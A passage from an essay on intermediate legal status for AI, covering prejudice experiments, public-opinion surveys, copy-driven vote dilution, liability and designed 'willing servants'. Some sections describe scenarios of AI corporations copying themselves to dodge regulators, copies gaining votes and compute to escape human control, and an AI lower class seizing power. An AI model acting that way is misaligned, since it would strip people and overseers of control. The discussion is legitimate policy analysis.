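These results give a legislature another reason to be careful about how it justifies an intermediate status. A statute that protected the AI translator because it suffers would describe it as a being with feelings, and that description lowered people's view of humans. A statute that let the translator sign contracts because it could keep promises would describe it more like the diagnostic program, which had no such effect. But if the translator does suffer, protecting people's opinion of one another would be a poor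 reason to hide its suffering or deny it protection.

Assimilation may also lower all humans by the same amount. They would remain equal to one another, but at a lower rank, and Waldron's principle requires the shared rank to be high. The harm to employees in these experiments suggests that the loss would be uneven in practice, because customers and managers have more power over workers than workers have over them.

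### Robots as common outsiders

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) defend the more hopeful view. They argue that people from different groups, such as Christians and Muslims, will notice how much they share when they compare themselves with machines. They ran six studies with 3,312 participants to test whether thinking about robot workers makes people more accepting of other races, religions, nationalities and sexual orientations.

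In one experiment, 323 people read either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a fad. Out of four groups, those who read about the takeover named an average of 0.38 that they would not want as neighbours, compared with 0.59 for the others. In another experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of such groups as doctors, politicians or their children's spouses. People who also had to rate a humanoid robot for these roles rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. That might reflect a new sense of common humanity, or it might be an ordinary contrast effect, since a prejudiced parent may find an immigrant son-in-law more acceptable when comparing him with a robot.

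In the experiment most relevant to legal status, 729 people acted as treasurers of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among workers of different races. When all the workers were human, participants gave black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance.

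Jackson and colleagues told participants that the robots lived and worked beside humans with relatively equal status, so a lower tier for robots wasn't needed for the pay gap to narrow. Because no group saw robots of lower status, we can't know from this experiment whether a lower tier would have reduced the gap more, less or not at all.

The other evidence is weaker. In an experiment with 583 people, writing about robots made participants identify with more human groups but did not reduce their prejudice overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that a distracting task or chance hid the effect. It reappeared in their last experiment, with 607 people. Their combined estimate of the effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. In data from 37 countries, however, they found that prejudice had risen more in the countries that automated fastest. Rising unemployment explained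 part of the difference.

Competition for work may explain why other researchers find that automation makes people less tolerant. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz report 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In seven of these, which used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also viewed immigrants more negatively. This remained true after the researchers controlled for political views and other worries about work, such as companies moving jobs abroad.

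They also ran an experiment in which participants chose whom an imaginary company should dismiss. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, some participants read that the company was restructuring and others that it was automating its work. Those who read about automation dismissed a larger share of the immigrants. This is closer to unequal treatment than a survey answer is, though the participants knew that nobody would lose a job.

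Jackson and colleagues had found the reverse in their first study. Among its 181 participants, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced. Their method may explain part of that result, because in their regressions they subtracted each participant's average from his or her answers, which tends to make a high score on one question go with lower scores on others. The much larger surveys are better evidence of how the two attitudes are related, but they do not show which causes which.

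Information about automation may also have no effect. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who told Americans that automation threatened more jobs than immigration or trade did. Their opposition to immigration and trade did not change. This result counts against the hope that machines will unite humans, because in real life people learn about automation while also worrying about their own jobs.

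These studies concern machines that take people's work, which AI systems can do while they are still legally property. An intermediate status would matter if it changed how people saw the competition. A translator might see software as a tool her employer bought, but see an AI agent with its own bank account as a rival. Jackson and colleagues suggest that seeing robots as a distinct social group could reduce prejudice, while seeing them only as an economic change could increase it. If they are right, legal recognition might reduce prejudice, though they have not tested this.

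### Three weeks with a chatbot

Jefferson was concerned with daily habits, but most of these experiments lasted minutes. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue, much as Kant did about animals, that repeated conversation with AI could shape such habits. People who think a chatbot is conscious may apply to it the mental patterns they use with humans, and then carry that treatment over to other people. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that governments might regulate how people treat AI, or what treatment its design invites, whether or not it has any experiences.

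Guingrich and Graziano later ran a randomised trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships.

Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They were also the people who most wanted company at the start. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a sign of how carry-over works, but they did not randomly assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike, so wanting company might have led people both to find it more human and to notice its influence more. The impact measure also included both helpful and harmful effects,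 so a high score does not mean relationships got worse.

The trial is reassuring about moderate use of a friendly chatbot, but it is weak evidence about the effects of having power over one. Participants did not have to give the chatbot orders, insult it or threaten to delete it, and the researchers did not record how participants treated strangers or subordinates.

### What legal protection would people give AI?

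*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports what 1,061 American adults thought the law should do about AI that could feel pleasure and pain, if such AI existed. The survey asked the same questions about eight other groups, four of which appear here:

| Group | Includes at least some persons | Should be able to sue in some cases | How far the law should protect it, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
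| Humans in the country | 91% | 91% | 94 |
| Humans outside it | 80% | 71% | 68 |
| Corporations | 54% | 67% | 48 |
| Animals | 48% | 48% | 73 |
| Sentient AI | 33% | 35% | 50 |

Only about a third of the respondents would let sentient AI sue, so an intermediate status with that right would have started without majority support. But they rated the legal protection such AI had at 24 and thought it should be about twice that.

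The respondents ranked groups differently depending on the right in question. They wanted more protection for animals than for corporations, but were more willing to let corporations sue. People who can separate rights like this may be able to give AI some rights without ranking it against humans. The lower figures for people abroad are harder to interpret. Some respondents may have valued these people less, while others may only have thought that a country's courts should deal mainly with people who live there.

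The published analysis doesn't relate people's answers about AI to their answers about foreigners. That comparison could show whether people who wanted more protection for AI wanted less for other humans or more for both, but not whether one attitude caused the other.

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have changed an AI system's legal status and then measured whether people still believed in human equality. Some of the closest evidence comes from three experiments, described by PsyPost, in which people who saw robots as a threat came to prefer more unequal social arrangements, perhaps because a clear ranking makes other people's behaviour easier to predict. The effect was weaker when people thought society could manage robots well. A legal status that made AI systems answerable for harm might provide that reassurance, but the researchers did not test this.

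A direct test would randomly assign participants to read one of five accounts:

- The AI translator is the property of its maker.
- It has an intermediate status because it understands less than a human does.
- It has the same intermediate status because its maker could produce thousands of copies.
- It has full rights.
- A translation company employs only humans.

All four descriptions of the AI would include the same abilities and signs of feeling, because Kim and McGill's results suggest that changing these alone could affect the answers.

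Participants would then judge cases that involved only humans. They might divide compensation between a surgeon and a cleaner with the same injury, or decide whether a bank could freeze a customer's funds without a hearing, once for a judge and once for a man with dementia. The difference between the paired answers would measure how strongly they ranked people. If ranking minds by understanding encourages people to rank humans, the second account of the translator should produce a larger difference than the third, even though both give the translator the same rights.

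Researchers would need about 400 people per account, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two accounts. A sample of that size is affordable, and smaller than the combined sample of Jackson and colleagues. But a study done in one sitting would measure only how people respond to a description of a law.

In a longer trial, people could work with an AI translator for several months. Some could overrule or delete it at will, while others would be bound by a contract it could enforce. Researchers could then compare how the two groups treated a human assistant. Jefferson's claim was about children who grow up giving orders, so testing it would take years. Researchers would probably have to compare families that had chosen their own machines, which would again make it hard to tell cause from correlation.

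## What changes when the lower class can be copied, owned and designed?

Slaveholders owned people, so owning a lower class is not new, but human lower classes grew slowly. Virginia's enslaved population grew over decades through purchases and births, and West Germany spent eighteen years recruiting its guest workers. A firm that has trained one AI translator can run a million copies as soon as it has enough computers. The firm can also shape what these systems want, and they may be more capable than the people who rank above them in law.

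No human lower class had all these features, so much of the argument about them is conjecture. Companies provide some real evidence, since people can also create them in almost any number.

### A vote that multiplies

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any right granted to AI would lead towards humans losing power. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that an AI system could deserve natural personhood only if it had a single, lasting consciousness that belonged to one self and included good and bad feelings. They think current systems are probably not conscious, and that any consciousness these systems did have would not meet those conditions, partly because the systems run as swarms of copies.

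The "rights monster" could also arise if the law treated AI systems like companies. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that rights exist to free their holder from control, so granting them to AI means giving up some control over it. AI systems could then use their rights to campaign for more. People sympathise with a chatbot more readily than with a company, and unlike a river, a chatbot can argue its own case. A law like Delaware's draft would speed this up, because an AI system that ran a company could use the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections. If AI systems ever gained the vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters.

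Even a tiny vote would not prevent this. Suppose a state with 5 million human voters gives each AI system a hundredth of a vote:

| AI systems registered | Votes they cast | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 2% |
| 500 million | 5 million | 50% |

Even ten million copies could decide a close election. Running half a billion at once would take enormous computing power, but each might need to run only long enough to vote. Copies of one system would also probably agree with one another far more than members of any human class. If their maker had shaped their opinions, the maker would in effect hold all their votes. That would be owner advantage as well as upward spread.

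Companies cannot vote in American state or national elections, but about 40 towns and cities in Delaware let landowning companies, trusts and similar bodies vote in certain circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* (2026) reports that in 2018 one landowner in Newark, Delaware, voted 31 times through separate companies. Newark then abolished voting by companies.

Fenwick Island, a beach town of about 400 residents, still lets companies, trusts and partnerships vote. In its 2024 election they cast 109 votes, or 23% of the total. That implies people cast about 365, so these entities would have needed another 257 votes for a majority. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, but a judge dismissed the case in 2026. According to WHYY's *'The stuff of science fiction'*, he found no breach of the rule "one person/entity, one vote", though he admitted that the idea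 of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town was frightening. The ACLU has appealed (WMDT, *ACLU-DE Appeals Voting Suit Against Fenwick Island*, 2026).

This is good evidence that someone who can create voters might do so, and that a legislature might let artificial bodies vote beside humans. However, the mayor of Fenwick Island says that most of the artificial bodies that vote there are family trusts. A company can vote in the town only if it owns property there, and there are only about 800 properties. Because nobody can copy land, this rule limits the number of votes. Votes that came with AI personhood would have no such limit.

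### Counting minds that split

In *New in Draft*, a post about his work on unhumanlike AI, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. A waiting period would stop this, but making cognitively mature adults wait eighteen years, as human children do, seems excessive. Seven years would be closer to what immigrants often wait for citizenship, but it would only postpone the problem by a few elections.

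Robo-Elon could also make his duplicates the day before a census. If the census counted them, they might add to his state's seats in Congress without casting a vote, as slaves did under the three-fifths clause. An American congressional district has about 760,000 people, so a million duplicates would be worth more than one seat.

These examples assume that we can count the voters. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some or all of them. Suppose the AI translator splits every morning to serve a hundred clients and merges every evening. If each copy had a vote, the translator would have a hundred votes at noon on election day and one at night. The law could give a single vote to all the copies of one original. But human twins have separate votes despite their shared origin, and two copies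 that separated ten years ago and have worked in different towns since then may have little in common except their origin.

Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no determinate answer to how many people such a being is, and that we might count it as one person for some purposes and more than one for others. "One person, one vote" would then no longer settle who gets how much power. Officials would have to choose how to count, and whoever influenced that choice could influence the election.

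Copying would also affect anything else a government gives to each person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced minds could together have very strong claims to resources and influence. If every person were entitled to $1,000 a month, a million new AI persons would cost $12 billion a year. A government could not keep paying this unless it controlled how many AI persons anyone created. Human reproduction has rarely posed this problem, because children take years to raise and their parents bear much of the cost.

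### Would narrower rules be enough?

The simplest reply to Hoel and Aguirre is to grant commercial rights without the vote. AI Frontiers suggests that a legislature worried about copies could ban AI systems from voting, or from using bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on voting would solve the problem in the table without stopping the translator from running its business. A ban on bank accounts would go much further, since it would make it hard for the translator to keep what it earned.

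Hoel would answer that a narrow ban would not last once AI systems had rights they could use to attack it. Company law partly supports this, since American companies have used one constitutional right to argue for others. But companies still cannot vote outside a few towns, and American Samoans have remained non-citizens for 126 years even though they can sue. Rights can therefore grow without leading to full membership. Neither precedent closely matches the case of AI, because Samoans could not copy themselves and companies needed human lawyers to argue for them.

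Human voters might also resist extending full rights to AI systems. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 experts to forecast public opinion after the creation of the first digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experience. About 50 answered these questions. The median forecast was that half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm, but only 30% would favour further civil rights. This suggests that moving from limited rights to full ones would be politically difficult. However, these forecasts are informed guesses about minds that may never exist, and the experts disagreed widely.

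Copies of an AI system could accumulate property as well as votes. Schwitzgebel suggested capping an AI system's wealth at a generous middle-class level, but with a cap of $500,000, a million copies could together hold $500 billion. To prevent that concentration of wealth, a legislature would have to apply the cap to all copies under common control. It would also have to decide whether copies are under common control if they have the same goals but nobody gives them orders.

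Copying weakens liability in the same way. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes an analysis by Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank. Suppose an owner divides its business among 1,000 AI entities, each with limited liability and $10,000 in capital. If one of them causes $1 million of damage, the victim can collect only $10,000, although the entities together hold $10 million. If the law pooled the liability of all entities under common control, the victim could recover the full $1 million.

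Zucca points out that pooling would not be enough when many entities run on the same model. A defect in the AI translator's model could ruin contracts for thousands of clients on the same day and exhaust even the pooled funds. He therefore wants model developers to be liable for harm from defects and to hold capital to pay for it. Zucca is reasoning from economic incentives rather than studying existing AI entities, but owners of ordinary companies have long used subsidiaries to limit what creditors can reach.

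*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Hoel and Aguirre's worst case for "machine corporations", their term for companies run entirely by AI. In it, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the others move its assets, file lawsuits and set up replacements. Prison does not deter them because they have no human manager to lock up. If breaking a rule would earn $1 million and carry a 20% chance of a $3 million fine, the expected fine is $600,000, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. A human manager would also have to consider the risk of jail.

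Hoel and Aguirre's remedy is to require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for its actions. They also want a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor. They admit they have not solved the problem of people being paid to pose as the responsible human. Under their remedy, an AI translator could not truly control its own business, but it could still work inside a human-controlled company.

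Salib and Goldstein think humans would be safer if AI systems had limited rights, because trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. But they recognise that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used them to become so strong that it no longer feared a fight or needed to trade. Copying seems to be one way to do this, since an AI translator with a right to property could spend its fees on computers to run more copies of itself and become much more powerful. Their argument therefore supports limits on how an AI system can expand.

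Alexander and Simon argue that an off-switch would usually be lawful even for an AI system that was a natural person, which counts against Hoel's claim that rights inherently mean losing control. Their argument is persuasive for a single AI translator on a known server. If there were a million copies, some of them abroad, a hearing for each could overwhelm the courts, and a joint hearing might overlook differences between the copies. Neither side has evidence from an AI system with rights, because none exists.

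### Who keeps the money?

Owners of AI can gain power over other people whatever legal status AI has. Suppose the translator earns $100,000 a year and costs $20,000 to run:

| Legal position | Who gets the remaining $80,000 | Who pays first if it harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| Property | its maker | usually its maker, if a court finds someone liable |
| It runs a company that its maker owns | its maker | the company, up to what it has |
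| It has its own account but owes its maker for creating it | its maker, until it repays the debt | the translator |
| It has its own account and no debt | the translator | the translator |

A system in the third position would be in a similar position to the English servants who owed Virginia planters years of labour in return for their passage. If the maker could set the size of the debt, or the rent for the translator's servers, the maker could keep taking the whole $80,000 indefinitely, even though the system was legally free. So a right to keep earnings would need rules about debts and access to computers.

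Only the fourth position clearly reduces the maker's advantage, but it does not make any other human richer. The human translator who lost work still has no job, and an AI system now has the money its maker would have had. A government could tax the $80,000 in any of the four positions. Inequality among humans would therefore depend less on whether AI has a legal status than on taxes and who owns the companies that build AI.

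Owners also seek legal advantages from AI while it is property. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how companies claim constitutional protection for what their systems produce and then avoid responsibility for it. Elon Musk's company xAI told a court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot Grok was an expressive act. The year before, when Grok praised Hitler, xAI had blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. OpenAI used a free-speech defence against the parents of a teenager who had killed himself, and also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is". In these cases the companies are using their own rights, so a ban on AI personhood would not prevent such claims.

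Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, fear that rights for machines would make this worse. They think such rights would resemble corporate rights, which they blame for weakening workers, consumers and voters. The concern is reasonable for a status that leaves the owner in control, but it applies less well to an AI translator whose owner has no access to its money.

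The writer Cory Doctorow objects even to discussing the question. In *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy*, published on his blog Pluralistic in July 2026, he argues that firms sell AI to employers as a worker they can shout at and never have to thank. He says that only slaves are treated this way, and that AI appeals to bosses who dream of having slaves. He thinks anyone who campaigns for robot rights accepts that the chatbots an employer has bought are people. Since these people get no moral consideration, he argues, the campaign confirms the sales pitch that the employer has bought "a worker who neither deserves nor demands rights".

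Doctorow accepts that extending rights to animals and nature has helped people treat one another better, but he expects AI personhood to do the opposite, as he thinks corporate personhood did. His argument about the sales pitch is a guess about how employers think, and nobody seems to have tested whether talk of robot rights makes them more eager to buy AI. A law that gave AI workers enforceable claims would also make the pitch less convincing, because employers would owe them something.

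That leads to the opposite argument, that workers without rights undercut workers who have them. German unions insisted on equal pay for guest workers for this reason. In the American South, employers could hire slaves from their owners, which held down the wages of poor whites. If an employer can use an AI system without paying it, giving it rest or facing a lawsuit from it, human workers may have to accept worse terms to keep their jobs. They would then have a selfish reason to support rights for AI.

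Copying weakens this argument. Suppose a human translator charges $50 an hour and an hour of AI translation costs 20 cents in computing. If anyone can start more copies, competition will push the price towards 20 cents whether the fee goes to the AI system or its owner. Letting AI systems keep their earnings would barely help the human translator, and the AI systems would have little left after paying for their servers. The price would stay high only if the law limited copying or set a minimum wage for AI, or if one firm controlled the best model. The owner's advantage would be greatest in that last case, where the firm could keep most of the gain while the AI remained property.

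### Servants who want to serve

Slaves wanted freedom, and Turkish workers in Cologne wanted to live with their families. A maker might train the AI translator to want only to translate well, and then it might never ask for wages, a vote or a day off.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends building robots that want to serve, even if they are persons. His 2007 paper *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* argues that slavery forces people to act against their will, while these robots would be doing what they want. Nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution gave many humans a wish to raise children, and we do not consider parents slaves for acting on it. Critics reply that his reasoning would also permit engineering humans who want to serve. He answers that few moral theories can explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations do not apply to robots.

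Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He imagines parents who have a child genetically engineered to live entirely for their benefit. If the child developed a harmless wish of its own, someone would rewrite its mind. Barnett expects most people to find this horrifying, and he sees no reason why they should react differently if the mind were artificial.

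Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza object to the servant's attitude towards itself. In a 2020 essay they describe Sun Probe, a conscious AI designed to enjoy flying into the Sun for the sake of science. It dies happily, but they think its makers have wronged it by giving it too little regard for its own life. They would require designers to give an AI with humanlike moral status enough self-respect to value itself properly and enough freedom to reconsider its values. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing such AI systems to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

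Petersen is right that a new mind has no earlier wishes for its designer to override. But a firm gains from making the translator eager to work unpaid, whereas evolution did not give parents their desires in order to profit from them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's rule is a partial compromise that would let a translator enjoy serving as long as it could change its mind, so the maker would have to accept that some translators might leave.

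A maker could also get willing workers by selecting the copies that agree. If an AI translator refused a job, the maker could restore a backup from the day before and reword the request until one version agreed. Refusing work gives human workers bargaining power because an employer cannot restore them to the day before they refused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a right for AI systems to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that have objected.

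Servants designed to be content would probably reduce the pressure for upward spread, since they would not strike or petition. Some pressure would remain, because members of the upper tier can also demand change. British abolitionists campaigned against apprenticeship in the Caribbean, and German employers kept guest workers whom the government had meant to send home. But designed servants might sincerely say that they were happy and wanted no help, which would support their owners' case. Southern slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happy, but people who had escaped, such as Frederick Douglass, could testify that this was false.

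This could damage the norms that protect humans, because the principle that nobody exists to serve another would have an exception that seemed to work well. Customers used to an AI translator that never objects might also become less patient with a human translator who asks for more time. No study has tested this over the long term. The best trial of a companion chatbot found no overall harm to people's relationships, but its users were not commanding a servant. The reasoning would threaten humans more directly if parents or governments could shape a child's desires as firms shape an AI system's.

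Hoel and Aguirre propose that developers instead build "qualiaphobic" systems, networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them personhood would be morally consistent. If this worked, the problem of contented servants would not arise. But developers would need a theory of consciousness good enough to build from. The proposal also would not satisfy Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think a machine could be a person without having any experiences.

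### When the lower class is more capable

Members of a lower class can be more able than those above them, and have sometimes gained power without gaining rank. The emperor Claudius ran much of Rome's administration through freed slaves such as Narcissus and Pallas, who became richer than most senators. They remained freedmen in law, and senators resented having to flatter them. Claudius could rely on them partly because they owed their position to him. A president or chief executive might trust an AI system over human officials for the same reason, and the officials would lose influence while keeping their rank.

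In medieval Egypt, the lower class took over the state. Sultans bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, trained them as soldiers and freed them into regiments that were supposed to be loyal. In 1250 some of these soldiers, who were known as Mamluks, killed the sultan, and their leaders and successors ruled until 1517. These two cases show that a capable lower class can become powerful while its legal status remains low, or can seize the state. Both involved humans, so we cannot infer from them which outcome is more likely with AI.

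Greater ability might also give AI systems a claim to higher rank. Schwitzgebel describes two ways they could gain superhuman moral standing that do not depend on splitting. They might have far more of something that already matters in humans, such as reason or the capacity for joy, or they might have some valuable capacity that we cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. He notes that we do not give more moral weight to people who feel or reason more than others, so AI systems with greater ability might still be our equals. He presents the unknown capacity only as an abstract possibility, so lawmakers would have nothing to test for.

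Barnett thinks that humans could lose their dominance peacefully and still live well. He borrows a comparison of humanity to an aristocracy living off the labour of a highly productive AI population. During the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats lost much of their power over society, but many prospered by investing in the new industries. Most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humans might similarly own a shrinking share of a much larger economy, provided AI systems have enough legal freedom to pursue their goals within the law.

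The history is less comforting than this suggests. Many British landowners kept their fortunes, but revolutionaries in France and Russia took aristocrats' estates and killed many of them. Barnett acknowledges some violence and expects AI systems with legal freedom to have less reason for it, but nobody yet knows what goals those systems will have. Aristocrats also had skills and social connections that new industrialists valued, while humans may have little to offer AI systems that can do everything better.

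The comparison fits human equality even less well, because aristocrats owned the land, while most humans own very little that would earn an income from AI. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households. If AI labour replaced most wages and nothing else changed, a small group would live like aristocrats, and the rest would depend on their generosity or on the state.

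A government could give each citizen a share of the income from AI, as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. This would make citizens more equal to one another. But if the income came from AI systems that were property, every citizen would also have a reason to keep those systems in the lower tier, much as oil wealth gives Emiratis a reason to refuse citizenship to their workers.
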